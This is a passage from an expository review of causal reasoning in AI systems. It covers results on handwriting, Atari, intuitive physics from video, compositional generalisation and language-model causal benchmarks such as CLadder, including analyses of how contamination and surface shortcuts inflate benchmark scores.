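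The recordings also avoided the problem of the prize and the frog. The expert learned how each system worked through experiments that were in the recordings, so the networks had all the important information behind the expert's choices. If the expert had known the graph in advance, the expert could have skipped the experiments, and the recordings would have contained correct choices but no method for finding them.

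### Explanations and language models

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues also returned to the simulated rooms in which an agent uses a magic wand to find out whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward. Networks that imitated an expert learned to run these experiments and use the results, and they succeeded with new combinations of properties. After training on puzzles with at most two properties at the hard level, they solved puzzles with all three at the hard level.

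As in the earlier work with reward, predicting explanations during training helped the networks a great deal. When all three properties were perfectly confounded in training, the explanations again determined which property the networks used afterwards. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide what Pearl found missing from machine learning, a reference to the world outside the data.

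They then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had been trained only to predict text. They described a simplified wand game in words, with three objects and no movement, and put four complete games in the prompt. Only two properties, such as colour and shape, ever determined the reward in these examples, but a third property determined it in the test game. Chinchilla had to choose an object and which of its properties to change, then use the results to pick the right object in the final round.

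When the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, Chinchilla generalized to whichever of the three properties the researchers had left out. Without either, it had some success with the two familiar properties but failed to generalize to the third. It also did far better than chance when the researchers added an unexpected fourth object to the final round.

However, the prompts gave Chinchilla a lot of help. For each condition, the researchers tried ten prompts on new games with the familiar properties and kept the best one. The expert in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. When the researchers used an expert who stopped experimenting after finding the answer, Chinchilla's performance on texture fell sharply, because the examples no longer showed anybody testing texture. The experiment shows that a language model can extend a demonstrated method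 to a new case, but not that it can design an experiment without an example to follow.

Chinchilla is far less capable than the language models of 2026, but it was trained only to predict text, which makes it a better test of what a network can learn from prediction alone. Most current assistants have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their successes could be partly due to that.

Some ordinary text resembles the expert's recorded experiments, and some resembles the prize game. A scientific article or a programmer's account of fixing a bug often describes what somebody tried, what happened and why, and a model can learn a method of investigation from it. A bare statement about what is on a menu leaves out how the writer knows, so a model may learn from it only to sound as if it has investigated.

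## Later results on handwriting, video games, physical events and new combinations

Most of the networks described so far solved puzzles that researchers had designed to test causal reasoning. Lake and colleagues based their 2017 argument on more ordinary abilities, such as recognising a new letter, learning to play a video game or judging whether blocks will fall. Researchers have kept testing networks on these abilities, and the results vary considerably between them.

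### Handwriting

In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed three years of work on their collection of handwritten characters. They wanted a single system to do the challenge's five tasks: recognise a character from one example, work out how somebody drew it, draw new examples of it, invent further characters for an unfamiliar alphabet, and invent characters from scratch.

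Networks had improved most at recognition, partly because researchers had made the test easier. In the original version, the 20 characters to choose from all came from the same alphabet. In many later papers, researchers mixed alphabets, which makes the characters easier to tell apart. They also rotated each character in steps of 90 degrees, which gave the networks four times as many characters to train on.

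The three researchers retrained a prototypical network, one of the best of the new methods, to see how much this mattered. The network turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the candidate whose numbers are closest to those of the image it is trying to match. Training on many small recognition tests brings the numbers for images of the same character closer together.

| Characters to choose from | Practice characters | Errors |
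|---|---|---|
| Mixed alphabets | 4,800, including rotated copies | 4.0% |
| One alphabet | 3,856, including rotated copies | 6.0% |
| One alphabet | 964 | 13.7% |
| One alphabet | 146 | 30.1% |

BPL, the program that represents characters as pen strokes, had an error rate below 5% on the one-alphabet test even with the smallest practice set. With 146 practice characters, the newer method did worse than the ordinary convolutional network of 2015, which had an error rate of 23%.

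One network beat both BPL and people on the one-alphabet test, with an error rate of 1.5%. It compares two images by switching back and forth between them. It had no built-in representation of strokes, so a network can evidently recognise characters at a human level without a model of how a pen produces them. But it needed training on 30 alphabets, including rotated and distorted copies of the characters, while most people know one or two alphabets.

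That qualification still applied in later work. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most researchers still used the easier test, and cites the Omniglot team's view that networks reached human level on the harder one only with heavily altered copies of the data. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) says that methods had become almost perfect at Omniglot recognition, and offers a harder set of characters as a replacement.

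The drawing tasks are a better test of causal models because the system has to produce a character, not just pick it out. By 2019, several networks could invent convincing characters. When they redrew a particular character, they often varied it too much or too little, or produced smudges without distinct strokes. No new system had attempted all five tasks. In their review, Lake and colleagues blamed this partly on training from images alone, and they re-released the recordings of pen movements in a simpler format so that networks could learn from them too.

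### Video games

Later work largely overcame the slow learning that Lake and colleagues criticised in the DQN. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) describes EfficientZero, a system that played each of 26 Atari games for only two hours. Its median score was 116% of the human score and its mean was 190%. The DQN had a median of 96% and a mean of 220% on the same games, after 500 times as much play. The median is the better guide because a few very high scores can pull up the mean.

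EfficientZero is a model-based system whose networks learn to predict what will follow from each action, and it searches through possible futures before each move. It started each game from scratch, without the rules or any built-in knowledge that the screen shows objects. A network without human-like prior knowledge can therefore learn many games in the same amount of practice time as the professional tester had. This fits the 2017 view that models make learning faster, but it counts against the idea that engineers must build the knowledge into those models.

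EfficientZero beat the human score on only 14 of the 26 games, so its averages don't show whether it did so on any particular game, including Frostbite. Its two hours of play were also much longer than the 15 minutes Ullman took to overtake the professional's average.

Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach with EMPA, the "Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent". EMPA starts with assumptions similar to an infant's, namely that the world consists of objects that obey physical regularities and that some of these objects are agents with goals. It learns a theory of each game by Bayesian inference, combining how plausible a theory was beforehand with how well it explains what has happened. It explores by taking actions that should reveal unknown causal relations, then uses what it has learned to plan.

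Both systems learn a model of the game, but EMPA's designers decided in advance what kinds of things it could contain. This should help most with the changed goals that Lake and colleagues proposed for Frostbite, because rules about how objects behave stay true whatever the player's goal is. EfficientZero's networks also learn to predict the reward, and those predictions would be wrong under a new goal. The usual Atari benchmark counts only the ordinary score, so it can't measure how much this matters. Fast learning on it addresses the 2017 criticism about practice time, but not the one about flexibility.

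### Physical events

Developmental psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible event, they presumably expected something else. Researchers adapt this test to networks by giving a network the first part of each video and measuring its error in predicting the rest. The network passes if its error is larger for the impossible version, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

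*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a system built for such tests. PLATO receives video frames already divided into objects, and each object keeps the same label from frame to frame. One network compresses each object's appearance into 16 numbers, and another predicts those numbers for the next frame from the objects' histories and interactions. The training videos showed simulated objects rolling, colliding and falling into containers, but never the test events.

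The researchers made the impossible videos by splicing possible ones together, so both kinds contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. PLATO therefore could not succeed just by detecting a strange image or a sudden jump. For comparison, they trained a network that could represent each scene with as much capacity as PLATO but did not divide the scene into objects.

| Principle | PLATO | Network without objects |
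|---|---|---|
| Objects follow unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The part of PLATO that predicts motion averaged 75% after training on only 28 hours of video. Without retraining, PLATO also scored between 77% and 97% on another group's videos, which included unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins.

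These results support the claim that a learner benefits from representing the world as objects. They don't show that a network can find the objects on its own, because the simulator supplied them. PLATO did learn the physics from training, since an untrained version failed. Its design is close to what Botvinick and colleagues recommended in 2017, which was to build in a few general assumptions and learn the rest from data. Botvinick was also one of PLATO's designers. In informal trials, representing the world as objects helped much less when the training videos resembled the test videos, so built-in structure may matter most when the two differ.

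Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a general video network without built-in representations of objects. V-JEPA is trained to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts a second network's summary of the missing parts rather than their pixels, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. It scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes, 66% on a second set called GRASP and 62% on a third. A smaller version trained on 128 hours of video, replayed many times, scored more than 70% on each property in IntPhys.

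Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics without hardwired knowledge of objects. If so, the 2017 prediction was wrong about physics. But V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions, which involve one object acting on another and are closest to causal knowledge. The researchers also picked the length of video context that gave the best score for each property, so the 66% score is a best case. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on GRASP with one fixed setting, though that setting may have suited it badly.

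Harder videos removed most of the remaining advantage. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more complex and realistic scenes and found that most models performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether the right kind of video would help. They trained a V-JEPA network on video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children and compared it with other networks on the same test.

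| | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, children's head cameras | 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA, online tutorials | 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2, mixed videos | over 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

The largest training set amounts to nearly 200 years of continuous viewing, so a shortage of video can't be the whole explanation. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by moving and handling things, which a camera doesn't record. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their head-camera footage was also only a small sample of what a child sees.

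V-JEPA 2 may have learned more physics than its prediction error reveals. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible events using the network's internal activity. It was right 58% of the time on IntPhys 2, against 50% for a classifier that used basic image statistics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% with a more elaborate classifier, but only 41% with a simple one. These classifiers learned from labelled examples of impossible events, so some of their accuracy may come from that training rather than from V-JEPA 2.

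Hristov and colleagues also ran an experiment that casts doubt on the surprise test itself. In their videos, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. The ball should stop at the platform and keep falling through the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether there was a platform or a gap. The model would therefore have passed a test that used only the gap, and seemed to know about gravity, even though its error was lower when the ball passed through the solid platform than when it came to rest there.

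In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the extra error arises at the place and time of the violation. They tested a V-JEPA network on PLATO's test videos partway through its training on infants' head-camera footage. Judged by its error over the whole picture, the network got 66 of 150 pairs right, but in 19 of those 66, the error at the violation alone gave the wrong answer. In another 24 pairs, the error at the violation gave the right answer, but error in the rest of the picture outweighed it. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training, so this doesn't show that all surprise scores are misleading. But a high score needs this kind of check before it can count as evidence of intuitive physics.

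### New combinations of words

A child who learns to skip can understand "skip backwards" without being taught the phrase. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks have nothing that guarantees this ability. In 2018, Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested it with SCAN, a set of instructions such as "walk twice" that a network must translate into actions such as WALK WALK. In one version, networks see "jump" only by itself in training and are then tested on combinations such as "jump around right twice". Networks that did very well on ordinary instructions failed badly on these combinations.

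Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that a change in training could fix this. Their network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no added machinery for handling symbols. It learned from 100,000 invented languages as follows:

1. A program makes up a language. Some words stand for colours, and others are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them.
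2. The network receives 14 examples from the language and a new instruction.
3. It produces a row of colours, and gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the error.
4. The next language gives the words new meanings, so memorising the old ones is useless.

Lake and Baroni tested the trained network, with its weights frozen, on a language that 25 people also learned. In this language "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" alternates its neighbours. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Interpreting "wif blicket dax kiki lug" requires both rules and gives blue, green, red, green.

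People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. The two also made similar kinds of mistake, such as giving every word exactly one colour. This similarity is less surprising because Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed such mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate they had observed in people.

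The method also worked on SCAN's combinations with "jump". A transformer got 99% of them wrong with ordinary training, but 0.2% after training in which the words kept swapping meanings. On COGS, which tests converting English sentences into logical form, errors with new words and word combinations fell from 6% to under 1%. But the network failed on every SCAN item that required a longer answer than those in training, and on every COGS item with more complex sentence structures.

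Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method works only if a new language is of the same general kind as the training languages. Whether this limit makes the network less like people depends on how people handle new combinations, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes two possibilities. People may be able to handle truly unfamiliar kinds of combination, in which case the network is a poor model of them. Or they too may have practised on so many related problems that a "new" one is rarely new in kind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) takes the stricter view that a system with human-like systematicity shouldn't make unsystematic errors at all. But the people in the experiment made errors on a fifth of the instructions, so a standard that allows no errors would exclude them too.

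A more damaging criticism is that the network sometimes fails on languages of the kind it was trained on. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the original training, and their network answered 95% of the standard test questions correctly. But they found that 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule types that had already occurred in training, and that most questions were short, so a network could do well mainly by putting new words into familiar patterns.

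Their best experiment used two simple rules, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps them in order. Both rules were of a familiar type, and the network could reproduce every example it received. They asked it to apply the rules alternately, three times in all, such as reverse, keep, reverse. When they posed the inner and outer parts separately, the network got both right at least 98.8% of the time. On the whole question, it was never right in one arrangement and right 2.6% of the time in the other. In the first arrangement, it usually answered as if all three rules were reversals. Lake and Baroni had released a version trained without human-like mistakes, and it behaved the same way.

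This is strong evidence that the network had not learned to apply rules in general, since it had all the parts of the answer and only had to combine them. It doesn't show that the network is unlike people, because nobody has given people the same questions. The evidence also comes from only one small network. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that large language models have a similar weakness, but they didn't test any.

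### Teaching a network what to expect

Meta-learning can also give a network assumptions that researchers have written down explicitly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths began with a Bayesian model that gives higher probability to languages with short descriptions, such as "one or more copies of AB". They drew thousands of languages from the model and used them to adjust a network's starting weights, so that the network would do well on a new language after a little ordinary training.

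They tested the resulting network on 56 languages it had not seen. It learned from about as few strings as a Bayesian program designed for the task, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian program. Unlike that program, it could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. Its advantage over an ordinary network on the English data was small when trained on all of it and larger when trained on less. The advantage appeared mainly in sentences with repeated nesting, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

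Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, reply that the network acquired a good starting point and not a lasting preference for simple languages. When they trained it for longer, its predictions for new strings got worse, whereas a Bayesian learner normally resists this kind of overfitting. They also object to the original scoring, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which appear in training. In one of the languages, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, the network could tell where a string should end for up to 38 As but no more. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and could handle any number.

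Memorisation alone does not explain the rise from 16 to 38, so the training gave the network something useful. But people wrote the assumptions, as they did for the simulated worlds used to train Do-PFN, and the network learned an approximation of them that works best near its training examples.

### How the 2017 prediction has fared

These experiments bear on what Lake and colleagues predicted about generic networks in intuitive physics and compositionality, but not in intuitive psychology. The prediction about physics has held up better than it seemed to in early 2025. V-JEPA, a generic network, learned some regularities about objects, but the results on harder videos and the falling-ball experiment make it difficult to call this genuine understanding.

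The prediction about compositionality was too pessimistic. Lake helped to show that a standard transformer could learn to combine new words about as accurately as people. A defender could still argue that this is not "genuine" compositionality, because the same network failed to chain two rules it could apply separately. The network also practiced on many invented grammars, which Lake and Baroni say is not a realistic account of child development, although they think children may improve through practice in a broader sense.

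The prediction set no limit on training data, so the claim about learning speed has to be judged separately. Extra training data explains much of the success in handwriting, where error rates rose steeply when networks trained on fewer alphabets. It explains little of the success in Atari, where EfficientZero needed only two hours of play per game. In physics, the amount of data has made surprisingly little difference, since 128 hours of video were enough for the simple scenes but 1.73 million hours were not enough for the complex ones. Networks will probably need a different kind of experience or a different design to handle the complex scenes.

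## Language models answering written causal questions

Researchers can ask a language model in plain words what causes what, or what would happen if somebody intervened, whereas they have to infer a video network's intuitive physics from its prediction errors. Many have tested language models this way since 2023, and the scores range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, sometimes for the same model. A right answer may come from causal reasoning, but the model may also have recalled a fact from its training text, picked up a cue in the wording, or encountered very similar questions before.

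### Four kinds of question

Most written tests use one or more of these kinds of question:

- Some ask for a known cause, such as whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse. A model can answer from memory.
- Some ask what follows from a list of correlations. Suppose that A, B and C are the only variables, that A and C are each correlated with B, and that A and C are unrelated to each other. Does A cause B? It must, because if B caused A, then A and C would be correlated through B.
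- Some describe a causal graph, give probabilities and ask about an effect. The exercise example would become such a question if it listed the health rates and the size of each group, then asked whether making everyone exercise would improve health. The adjustment formula gives the answer.
- Some ask for a counterfactual. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, use invented words. In a shortened version of one item, Nuv causes Druk, Plog occurs only if Druk does not, Plog causes Zimb, and Zimb causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and sets off the rest.

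Some written causal questions test what a model already knows about causes. Others can include all the information needed for the answer, and can use letters or invented words so that prior knowledge doesn't help. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced two tests of this second kind: Corr2Cause, which is about correlations, and CLadder, which covers all three of Pearl's levels.

### The "causal parrots" argument

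Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT models scored highly at naming which of two variables causes the other. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) add that the models beat earlier methods at counterfactual questions, but they note that these questions were simple. Each typically stated one premise and asked what would have happened without it.

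In the same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which may talk about causality without being causal. On this view, a model that names altitude as a cause of temperature is repeating what people wrote after working out the connection. It would have learned correlations between words from the causal statements that tend to appear in text, without learning a model of the weather.

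Questions about familiar causes can't show whether a language model reasons causally, because a model that only repeats causal claims from its training text would give the same answers as one that reasons. A model that only repeats such claims should fail on new facts, on variables with meaningless names, and on stories that contradict what it has read. Learning causes from text doesn't rule out reasoning about them, however, since people also learn many causes second-hand, such as the moon's effect on the tides.

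In 2024, Haoang Chi and colleagues built a set of questions from new material to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Models scored lower on it than on older sets. This fits the parrot argument, although the new questions may also be harder. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% on yes-or-no questions about stories that agree with prior knowledge. A model that only repeats what it learned in training could score as well on these questions.

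Some typical errors also seem to come from patterns in the text the models were trained on. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models often reported a causal link between events that had none. One possible reason is that writers often say that one event led to another but seldom say that two events were unrelated. Alibaba's Qwen models, by contrast, often reply that there is too little information even when the passage contains enough.

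### Shortcuts in CLadder

CLadder seemed to avoid contamination. A program draws a causal graph and a set of probabilities, fits them into a story template and computes the yes-or-no answer. The program can produce new questions indefinitely, so a model can't have memorized them all. Jin and colleagues also found that replacing the nouns with nonsense words made almost no difference to the scores. They were cautious about the models of 2023, but later models improved steadily, and other researchers began to cite high scores as evidence of causal reasoning.

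Clarke, Karn and colleagues (October 2026) cast serious doubt on that evidence in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many small decision rules. Instead of the full text, it received only surface features, such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appeared. It was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for GPT-5.5 answering without step-by-step reasoning.

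The table compares it with two models that did reason in steps. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 50%.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Direct effect, ignoring intermediate steps | 81.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
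| All ten types | 86.8 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

In the exercise example, 82% of people who exercised were healthy, compared with 48% of those who didn't. A model that took the shortcut of just comparing these numbers would answer that exercise helps. The correct comparison, 70% if everyone exercised against 60% if nobody did, gives the same answer, so a yes-or-no question can't show which method the model used. The shortcut fails only when the observed difference is in the opposite direction from the causal effect, as with the drug that looked excellent in the records but would have killed three quarters of patients. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two probabilities in CLadder's intervention questions almost always gave the right answer.

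The collider-bias questions are even easier to exploit. They concern two variables with a common effect and ask whether one affects the other. The correct answer is "no" if the question asks whether it does, and "yes" if the question asks whether it doesn't. The generator sets the answer from the phrasing alone, without using the correlation in the story.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Removing the background conditions, the description of the graph or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing one or all of the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. In another test, GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it was almost always wrong after the researchers changed "hard-working" to "working".

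They conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder data in their training text. This is plausible because Jin and colleagues released 41,748 sample questions that others have copied widely. Another group reported that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

The study shows convincingly that a high CLadder score is not good evidence of causal reasoning, but its evidence that the models rely only on shortcuts is weaker. Surface features did not help the random forest on counterfactuals with fixed rules, yet GPT-5.5 got 94% right. On collider bias, where the phrasing alone determines the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% right, which would be surprising if it had learned the generator's patterns. Many of the stories also use everyday subjects, so a model might guess a missing graph or number by recalling general knowledge,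 which would not be contamination. The "hard-working" question belonged to a type on which GPT-5.2 scored 99% when it reasoned step by step, so its fragility may be limited to answers given without that reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in any of the tests covered here. There seem to be no comparable scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Counterfactuals about invented words

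CounterBench contains 1,200 yes-or-no counterfactual questions like the one about Nuv and Wrox, each with five to nine events. GPT-4o got 52.8% right when asked directly. A prompt that told it to write out the graph and reason in steps raised this to 75.8%, and most of the remaining errors were not about the graph. In the original version of the Wrox question, for example, GPT-4o correctly ruled out Druk but then also ruled out Plog, missing that Plog occurs when Druk is absent.

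Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter script, with worked examples, that has the model list the rules, follow Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals and check the result. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 89.4%, and that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 91.8%. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 58.9%. The better models could evidently carry out the procedure, but they needed explicit instructions.

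Clarke and colleagues used the same questions to test whether success on CLadder generalizes. Every commercial model, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The researchers interpret this as a failure to generalize, but their prompt limited the models to one-word answers. GPT-5.5 seems unlikely to be worse at these questions than GPT-4o with a script, so the prompt probably had a large effect on the scores.

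Their random forest, trained only on CLadder's surface features, answered 79.1% of CounterBench questions correctly. The fair baseline for GPT-4o's 89.4% is therefore closer to 79% than to 50%.

Some of the material is also unsound. In one worked example in the script, pexu causes kraz and hwax needs pexu without kraz, with no other factors involved. Somebody then observes hwax, which is impossible under those rules. Nevertheless, after practice and detailed guidelines, two doctoral students who had studied causal inference agreed with the answer key 97.75% of the time on a sample of 200 questions.

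### One passage, three levels

A model's scores on Pearl's levels are hard to compare if each level is tested with different stories. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 4,145 short passages with three multiple-choice questions, one for each level. One passage describes a patient with a blocked artery that went untreated for four hours while heart muscle died. The questions ask what caused the poor blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first screening.

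To limit how much models could answer from recall, the researchers kept only pairs of events that three language models all judged to have no inherent causal link when shown no passage. A model that relies on its general knowledge over the passage should therefore do badly. Each question has five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without worked examples in the prompt.

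| | Finding the cause | Predicting the result of an action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (a small model) | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The best models nearly matched people at finding causes but were 18 to 19 points behind on counterfactuals. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%, still clearly below the human score.

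Each wrong option represented a particular kind of mistake, so Li and colleagues could count how often a model made each kind. For Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, they report each kind as a percentage of the model's errors.

| Kind of wrong answer | Finding the cause | Result of an action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant fact | 45.6 | 21.4 | 16.5 |
| Claim with no basis in the passage | 28.9 | 45.9 | 50.5 |
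| Contradiction of the passage or question | 12.0 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 13.6 | 14.6 | 6.7 |

When asked for a cause, the model most often erred by choosing a true detail that was not the cause. On the harder questions, it more often chose an option with no basis in the passage. In the medical case, such an option might say that reopening the artery will halve the patient's risk of death, though the passage gives no such figure. Simple reversals of cause and effect were fairly rare at every level.

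These results are harder to explain by recall than the CLadder scores, and they show a weakness in the models of early 2026. But the three columns don't correspond exactly to Pearl's levels, because even the easiest question is about causes, whereas Pearl's lowest level is only about association. The model can also find the answer to that question directly in the passage, but it must infer the answers to the other two. Part of the decline may therefore reflect this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and most of the answer options, and people then corrected them. People disagreed with the answer key on 9% of the counterfactual questions, so a model with a perfect score might still have reasoned incorrectly on some of them.

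Some counterfactual questions have no answer key. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each reply into causal steps, checked whether the reply supported them, and graded the reply against a list of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3. The replies often skipped steps or went back to describing the actual world.

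The grader counted a causal step as valid if the reply clearly stated and supported it, whether or not it would hold in reality, so a score of 64.6 doesn't mean that 64.6% of the reply was true. The grader may also have favoured the top-scoring model's style, because the two models are closely related.

### The same problems for people and models

Answer keys matter less when the aim is to compare models with people. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four language models problems that 48 undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. Every problem had two independent causes of one effect. In one problem, big cities and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Participants might learn that a society has high mobility and big cities, and then rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to have low interest in religion.

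Problems like the following test for explaining away. Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and never otherwise. Out of 1,000 cars, 100 have a flat battery, 100 have an empty tank, and ten of these have both faults. Of the 190 cars that won't start, 100 have a flat battery, or 53%. But of the 100 with an empty tank, only ten have a flat battery, or 10%. Finding the tank empty makes a flat battery much less likely, because the empty tank already explains the failure. Someone reasoning only by association might conclude that it makes a flat battery more likely, since both faults are associated with a car that won't start.

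If nobody has tried to start the car, knowing the state of the fuel tank doesn't help predict the state of the battery. People tend to explain away too weakly and to treat one cause as a sign of the other even when they know nothing about the effect.

GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the reverse, rating the second cause as more likely when the first was present. Dettki and colleagues also fitted a small causal model to each set of answers. The fit was closer for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus (correlations of 0.88 and 0.89) than for people (0.78). However, the language models relied more than people did on prior knowledge of the subject. Their answers implied that one cause was noticeably stronger than the other, although nothing in the problems suggested this. People treated the two causes almost equally.

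Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models and without the help of background knowledge. They replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings in some versions and added irrelevant sentences in others. Most models explained away more strongly than people and correctly treated the causes as independent. Irrelevant text weakened this pattern in many models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers in every version.

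This is good evidence against the strong form of the parrot argument, because no training text describes how one random string affects another. A model had to apply a general pattern to unfamiliar names, and simple association would have produced wrong answers. But the evidence covers only one graph with three variables. Probability textbooks also discuss explaining away, so a model could have learned it as a rule for this kind of problem.

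The comparison doesn't show that the models were more accurate than people, because the problems give no probabilities and so have no single correct answer. Most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones, whereas people allowed for unstated causes. The models' reading suits a puzzle, but allowing for other causes may be wiser in a hospital. Dettki, Wu and Rehder acknowledge that their prompts didn't specify which reading to use, and that they had no human answers for the versions with random names or irrelevant text. Applying a causal graph more consistently than people do can evidently make a system reason less like them.

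### Training models on causal problems

Developers can train a language model directly on causal questions, but a higher score afterwards may only mean that it has learned the test. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on CLadder, which the models had probably never seen. All four answered between 52% and 64% of the questions correctly before training, over 80% after 2,000 examples, and over 94% after 16,000. The smallest, with three billion weights, improved at about the same rate as one ten times its size. The researchers see this as a sign of surface learning, since a larger model should have an advantage if the task requires reasoning. Some of the learning carried over to CounterBench, where the models scored between 59% and 72% after 4,000 examples, up from about 50%, but the random forest scored higher.

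*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is a test in which this kind of learning leads to wrong answers. It uses pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. One pair is "Do umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" (no) and "Does the monsoon cause both umbrella sales and traffic jams?" (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong. Other pairs reverse the pattern, so that a model can't succeed by learning that one form of question always gets a "yes".

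Models trained only on the answers did poorly, and models trained on the intermediate reasoning did better. When the researchers put irrelevant text in front of the reasoning, models that wrote out their steps lost more accuracy than models trained with the steps gradually hidden. Wang, Zhu and Li suggest that hiding the steps leads a model to learn the reasoning instead of imitating its wording. *CausalFlip* is a good test of resistance to misleading similarities but a weaker test of causal calculation, because anyone who knows what monsoons do can answer without calculating anything.

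Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, avoided familiar subjects and fixed question templates by generating new causal systems for training:

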